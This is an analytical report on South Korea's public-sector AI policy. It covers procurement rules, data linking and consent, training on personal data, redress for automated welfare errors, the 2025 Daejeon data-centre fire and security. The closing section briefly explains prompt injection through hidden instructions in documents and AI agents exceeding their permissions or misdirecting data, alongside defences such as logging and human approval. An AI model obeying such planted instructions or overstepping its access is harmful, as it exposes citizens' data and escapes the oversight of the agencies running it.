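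The two researchers propose different ways to bridge this gap. 김 wants a separate fund for trials that can be spent flexibly over several years, and a requirement to turn successful trials into full projects. 이 would bring in private investors. A company would pay to build the service and recover its money through user fees or, for internal systems, rent from the government. The US state of Utah built its online portal this way. This would save public money at the start, but it would require cash up front from suppliers, whose shortage of cash the first-customer policy is meant to relieve.

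Agencies also need a way to tell good AI products from bad ones. The OECD's *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea* describes criteria that the Public Procurement Service, the state's central buying agency, is still developing. Reviewers would assess whether the model suits the task, how robust and transparent it is, and how the supplier will manage risks over its lifetime. They would also check for ordinary software relabelled as AI. The service has used this work to design separate AI tracks in two of its buying programmes, but the criteria are not binding.

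### The National Assembly debate of 10 August

Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, brought buyers, suppliers and officials together on 10 August 2026 to discuss these rules. The fullest account is 남 (2026), in *[현장] 공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*. An association of IT service companies organised the event, so many attendees stood to gain from better-paid contracts.

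The main speaker, Kim Woo-je of Seoul National University of Science and Technology, pointed out that a supplier can build every function in the contract and still deliver a system too inaccurate to use. The cost of improving accuracy can also rise steeply. Kim therefore wanted agencies to agree on quality targets and run a trial before the main project, with a fast track for budgets and tenders. Under this proposal, a firm that worked diligently but missed the target in the trial would not face the usual penalties.

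Son Gyeong-ja, who heads a group of public-sector buyers, said that under the present rules, technology goes out of date before work begins and many large replacement projects end in lawsuits. Song Ho-cheol, who runs the company CrewOn AI, said the rigid process discourages the firms that understand AI best from bidding. Their agreement is useful because buyers and sellers usually have opposite interests in a contract.

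The ministries were sympathetic but cautious. The interior ministry official said that changes to budgets, lump-sum contracts and pricing would need talks between ministries, and that trials and protection for honest failure needed further study. The science ministry official wanted more real projects and cost data before designing new price rules. That request is reasonable but circular, because the current rules make such projects hard to run.

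Lee Ju-hee ended by saying that the task was bigger than expected and that reform should start with the State Contracts Act and other higher laws. A bill passed in July, just before the debate, made a smaller change by making it compulsory to have committees that review the scope of public software projects. Since August, there has been little public sign that the government has adopted the larger proposals.

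### Ha's past at Naver

Ha's former employer, Naver, stands to gain from several of these policies. It sells AI models and cloud services, so it could benefit if agencies buy more Korean AI or move to private cloud. 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* reports that Naver took part in the national foundation model project but is no longer in it. Ha now wants the Council to help redesign the evaluation, and a new frontier programme could give Naver another chance at state support.

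None of this shows that Ha has favoured Naver. The opposition's "revolving door" complaint was not about the company, and he has said that the review concerns the country's direction, not whether a particular company wins or loses. Many others share his criticism of the project. Still, he helped to build Naver's models and now has a say in how the state judges its rivals' models. If the Council joins the next evaluation, he could avoid much of the suspicion by leaving decisions that affect Naver to others.

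## Can people trust the state's AI with their data and their cases?

To pay people benefits they haven't applied for, the state has to know enough about them to work out what it owes. People now provide information for one claim at a time and can decide not to claim. Under the AI Action Plan, agencies would check the records of people who have not applied, and AI would play a growing part in the steps that follow.

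### Linking people's records

An income-tested benefit requires many more records than the child allowance. The Council (국가인공지능전략위원회) also wants care services to reach people before a crisis, and predicting one probably takes more intimate data, such as health records, than confirming a child's age.

Officials already check applications against state records, so some linking has a legal basis today. Further linking probably depends on the planned amendments to welfare law. These could be narrow, naming the benefit, the records and how long an agency may keep the result, or broad enough to let agencies combine whatever seems useful. The Council's vision is closer to the broad version, since the Council wants government data in a form that agencies can merge at any time.

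Merging records spreads mistakes. If a merged database lists a man with the income of someone who shares his name, every office that relies on it will get his case wrong. Merging also makes any leak more serious, and it tempts agencies to use welfare records for other purposes, such as chasing debts. Agencies could avoid much of this by exchanging answers instead of records. The welfare office would ask whether a household's income is below the limit, and the tax office would reply yes or no.

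The Council also wants to combine the property register with rental contracts, so that AI can spot fake leases and homes with several mortgages. This could protect tenants from losing their deposits, but it could also reveal where people live and what they owe. The justice ministry has until the end of 2026 to report on the benefits and side effects of publishing the register in real time.

### Reusing conversations from AI for All

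Ha proposed training Korean models on data from AI for All but, at least in 안's account, did not explain how users would agree to this.

People may tell an assistant about an illness, a debt or a divorce to find out what help they can get. They will also talk about people who have not consented, such as a parent who needs care. Once a company has trained a model on a conversation, it is difficult to remove the conversation's influence, so withdrawing consent later may have little effect.

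People's consent to share their data means little if they can't refuse and still use the service, particularly for those who rely on the assistant to deal with government offices. President Lee's "data dividend" would at least pay people for their data, though payment puts the most pressure on those who need the money.

The Action Plan proposes a more careful model, in which people could choose to donate data, including sensitive data, for AI training. The Council asks the science ministry to design rewards for donors, such as tax credits. Ha's cycle, by contrast, works best if nearly everyone's conversations are included.

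### Training on original personal data

A separate proposal would change privacy law for AI developers generally. The law already lets them use personal data for research, including industrial research, if they first pseudonymise it (alter it so that nobody can recognise the person). The Council argues that this spoils the data for some purposes. Developers need real faces to train self-driving cars and complete patient histories to train medical AI. The current method of joining pseudonymised records often fails to match one patient's records from several hospitals.

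The Council therefore wants to let developers train on original personal data in a secure cloud after a review. It has asked the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, to pursue the amendment and draft the detailed rules by the end of 2026. Applicants should be able to see the progress and result of their case within 30 days, or 15 if it resembles an earlier one.

The exception would cover data that a company has already collected, public data, and any other personal data that the company can lawfully access and process. Under that wording, a company that lawfully holds AI for All conversations could apply to train on them without pseudonymising them first.

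The prior review is the main protection. The Council mentions but does not recommend a looser alternative, in which the law would presume that training in an approved secure zone is lawful and officials would check only the finished product. It also concedes that there is no clear test for whether training fits the purpose for which people gave their data, so disputes are likely to continue. Reviewers with a 30-day limit would need such a test.

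The deadline for easing the law also comes a year before the commission's deadline, at the end of 2027, for working out how to prevent leaks from high-impact AI systems that learn from personal data. In late October 2026 the government was still preparing new rules to balance privacy against the use of data, according to ZDNet Korea's *개인정보 활용부터 재난 예방까지* (2026).

### When the state's AI gets a case wrong

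The Council warns that errors, bias and opacity in AI could violate people's basic rights when agencies use it to handle petitions, select people for welfare, enforce regulations, or hire and screen candidates. It considers the danger greater than in private companies because public systems reach more people. It also says that the more an agency depends on AI, the harder it is to tell who is responsible.

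Automatic welfare adds a kind of error that is hard to notice. Applicants who are turned down know about it and can object. But if software wrongly passes over someone who never applied, that person may receive no letter and have no decision to challenge. The state would have to look for such people itself, for example by checking a random sample of those the software left out.

Bad advice can do similar harm. 최 (2026) reports in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화* that on 25 August 2026 the interior ministry presented the cabinet with a strategy that includes AI counselling on petitions at any time. This would help people who can't call during office hours. But if the AI wrongly tells someone they don't qualify, they may never apply, and no official will know.

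Three days later, a new law on AI and data in public administration took effect and gave agencies a legal basis for using AI in policymaking and decisions. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?* (2026) judged the law's procedures for explanation, objection and human review inadequate. ETNews' *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야* (2026) reported an argument made at a meeting of administrative law scholars on 1 September that public AI must be able to explain its decisions and that people must be able to contest them.

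The more general AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a related gap. The Council says the act protects the "user" of an AI system when it should protect the person the system affects. In a welfare office, the user may be an official who judges a claimant with software the claimant never sees. The Council wants to correct this, but it also wants lighter duties and less paperwork for organisations that use AI. It considered delaying the act before it settled for amendments.

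### Ethics standards and the impact assessment

The plan contains two main safeguards against wrong decisions. The first is a set of ethics standards for public bodies, which the interior ministry was to write with the science ministry and the privacy commission by the end of June 2026. The standards should cover a system from design to evaluation and serve as a model for local governments. The Council describes them as rules that agencies must follow, but it sets no penalty for breaking them.

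On 10 June the ministry issued a guide for agencies adopting AI. 남 (2026), in *행정안전부, 공공부문 AI 도입·활용 가이드 배포*, describes it as a way to standardise projects, reduce wasted money and stop agencies from building incompatible systems. These aims are useful but differ from those the Council set for the ethics standards, so the guide does not show whether the ministry has met that deadline.

The public AI impact assessment could do more. Before an agency used a system, the assessment would examine its purpose, how it processes data and how it might harm people's rights. Agencies have had a legal basis for using AI in decisions since August, but in late September ZDNet Korea's *정부 AI·데이터 정책 한데 모은다* (2026) still described the assessment designed for such uses as something the interior ministry planned to introduce. The ministry has until the end of this month to decide which systems need an assessment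 and how it will work.

Several choices will determine how much the assessment is worth:

- It could cover every system that affects people's rights, or only those that make the final decision. The narrower version would miss software that ranks cases for an official who nearly always accepts the ranking.
- The agency could assess itself, or an outsider could do it.
- A bad result could stop the project, or merely go into a file.
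- The agency could repeat the assessment when it changes the model. This matters because the common AI platform makes changing models easy.

A strict assessment before a system enters use can reduce mistakes, but a person who has lost a benefit also needs an explanation and an official with the power to reverse the decision.

There has been more progress on openness. 강 (2026) reported in November, in *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련*, that the interior ministry had issued a rule on how agencies list and publish the services in which they use AI. The rule could fill the gap in public records that the OECD found. A list would show people where the state uses AI, but they would also need error rates to know how well it works.

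The ministry does recognise that testing matters. Lee Se-young, who directs its AI government policy, said in July that a public AI project should start with choosing the problem, then preparing the data, and then verifying the results, according to 이데일리's *이제 공공데이터는 사람이 아닌 AI가 읽는다* (2026).

### Should officials be immune when AI fails?

Besides these safeguards for citizens, the plan is meant to protect officials. The interior and personnel ministries and the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, were to draw up a package by the end of June 2026. It would set out in advance when officials who try AI are safe from punishment after an audit. Agencies would also write down before each project what could go wrong, record afterwards what did, and share the lessons.

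The case for immunity is good. An auditor can easily see a failed AI project but will rarely notice the harm done by an office that kept a slow paper process, so a cautious official does nothing. Officials are also more likely to write a candid report on a failure if the failure can't end their career.

The danger is that nobody answers for a mistake, because the official is immune from audit, the supplier can say it built what the contract specified, and the agency can blame the model. The Council's own warning about unclear responsibility applies here. Immunity from audit need not prevent a citizen from getting a decision reversed or receiving compensation, but the government should say so explicitly.

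The two ideas would be compatible if officials received immunity only if they completed the impact assessment, tested the system and kept a human review in place. But the plan's deadline for immunity fell six months before the deadline for the assessment, so any immunity rules issued on time could not have relied on a finished assessment.

### The fire of September 2025

A battery fire, not AI, caused the worst recent failure of Korea's digital government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a worker at the state's data centre in Daejeon was moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when one caught fire. The fire destroyed the room, and all 709 government systems in the centre stopped. Engineers restored 693 on site by mid-November and moved the other 16 to Daegu. Full recovery took 95 days, and the cabinet approved 178.2 billion won (about $120 million) in emergency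 funding.

President Lee told the Council to redesign the whole system. Ha, then his AI secretary, co-led the task force with Jung Jae-woong, who runs the technology company Atto Research. The task force's findings appear in the Council's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

The worker was moving the batteries to make the building safer. After a fire at a private data centre in 2022, the government tightened the rules for companies but was slower to fix its own sites. In June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities running the most important public systems still had no separate battery room. Nearly half the equipment for those systems was past its intended working life.

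Recovery also took a long time because none of the systems at the state's data centres had a second site running at the same time, ready to take over. One agency had asked for a backup arrangement for a top-grade system in March 2024, but the data centre operator refused the request until it had settled its policy. Responsibility was also split between the operator, which ran the machines, and the ministries, which each ran their own software, and nobody managed the risk to the whole. The operator had about 300 officials and relied on roughly 1,000 contractors.

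The main remedy is to match the backup to the importance of the system:

| Type of system | Example | Target recovery time | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core national | Resident registration | Within 1 hour | Two sites run at once |
| Essential public | The welfare portal Bokjiro | 3 to 12 hours | A standby site takes over |
| Important administrative | Budget and accounting | 1 to 5 days | Live copy of the data |
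| General | Agency home pages | None set | Backup copies stored elsewhere |

The government also tightened its battery rules in February 2026, plans to require yearly recovery drills, and will close the Daejeon centre by 2030. 비즈한국's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026) reports that the recovery programme will cover about 15,000 systems by 2030. That total overstates the protection, because the task force counted 8,207 systems still to cover after this year's work, and 7,373 of them would get only stored backup copies.

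The task force also wants most data not classed as secret, including data classed as sensitive, to move to private clouds. Its members included managers from Naver Cloud, KT Cloud, NHN Cloud and Samsung SDS, which could all gain business from this. These managers also know more than most officials about keeping large systems running, so their advice may well be right. But the 2022 fire was in a private data centre, and data moved to one would still need a second site.

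The government's AI plans would make another fire more harmful, although AI did not cause the last one. If people use one ID and one petition window for everything, a single failure could shut them out of every service at once.

### Leaks and AI agents

In 2026 the SME ministry's "Everyone's Startup" programme leaked participants' personal information and business ideas. 비즈한국 mentions the leak in an article on AI security but does not give its cause or size, so there are no grounds for calling it a failure of AI. Whether AI was at fault may not matter much to the people affected, and the plans for public AI would have the state hold and combine far more data.

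AI brings some new security problems. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads, and the assistant may follow them. An agent with access to several systems can also exceed its permissions or send data to the wrong place. The IT company LG CNS sells public bodies one defence, which combines a second AI model that checks requests for malicious intent with a filter that removes personal details.

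Good records are at least as important. An industry source told 비즈한국 that a public body can keep control only if it can trace each question, the model that answered it and the data the model used. The same records could help a citizen challenge a decision, if the agency has to hand them over.

The Council wants similar controls for AI agents: a log of their actions, blocks on unauthorised actions, human approval for certain permissions and a way to audit actions afterwards. The science ministry and the privacy commission have until the end of December 2026 to work out the details. AI for All, which is meant to include such agents, is due to open about two weeks before that deadline.
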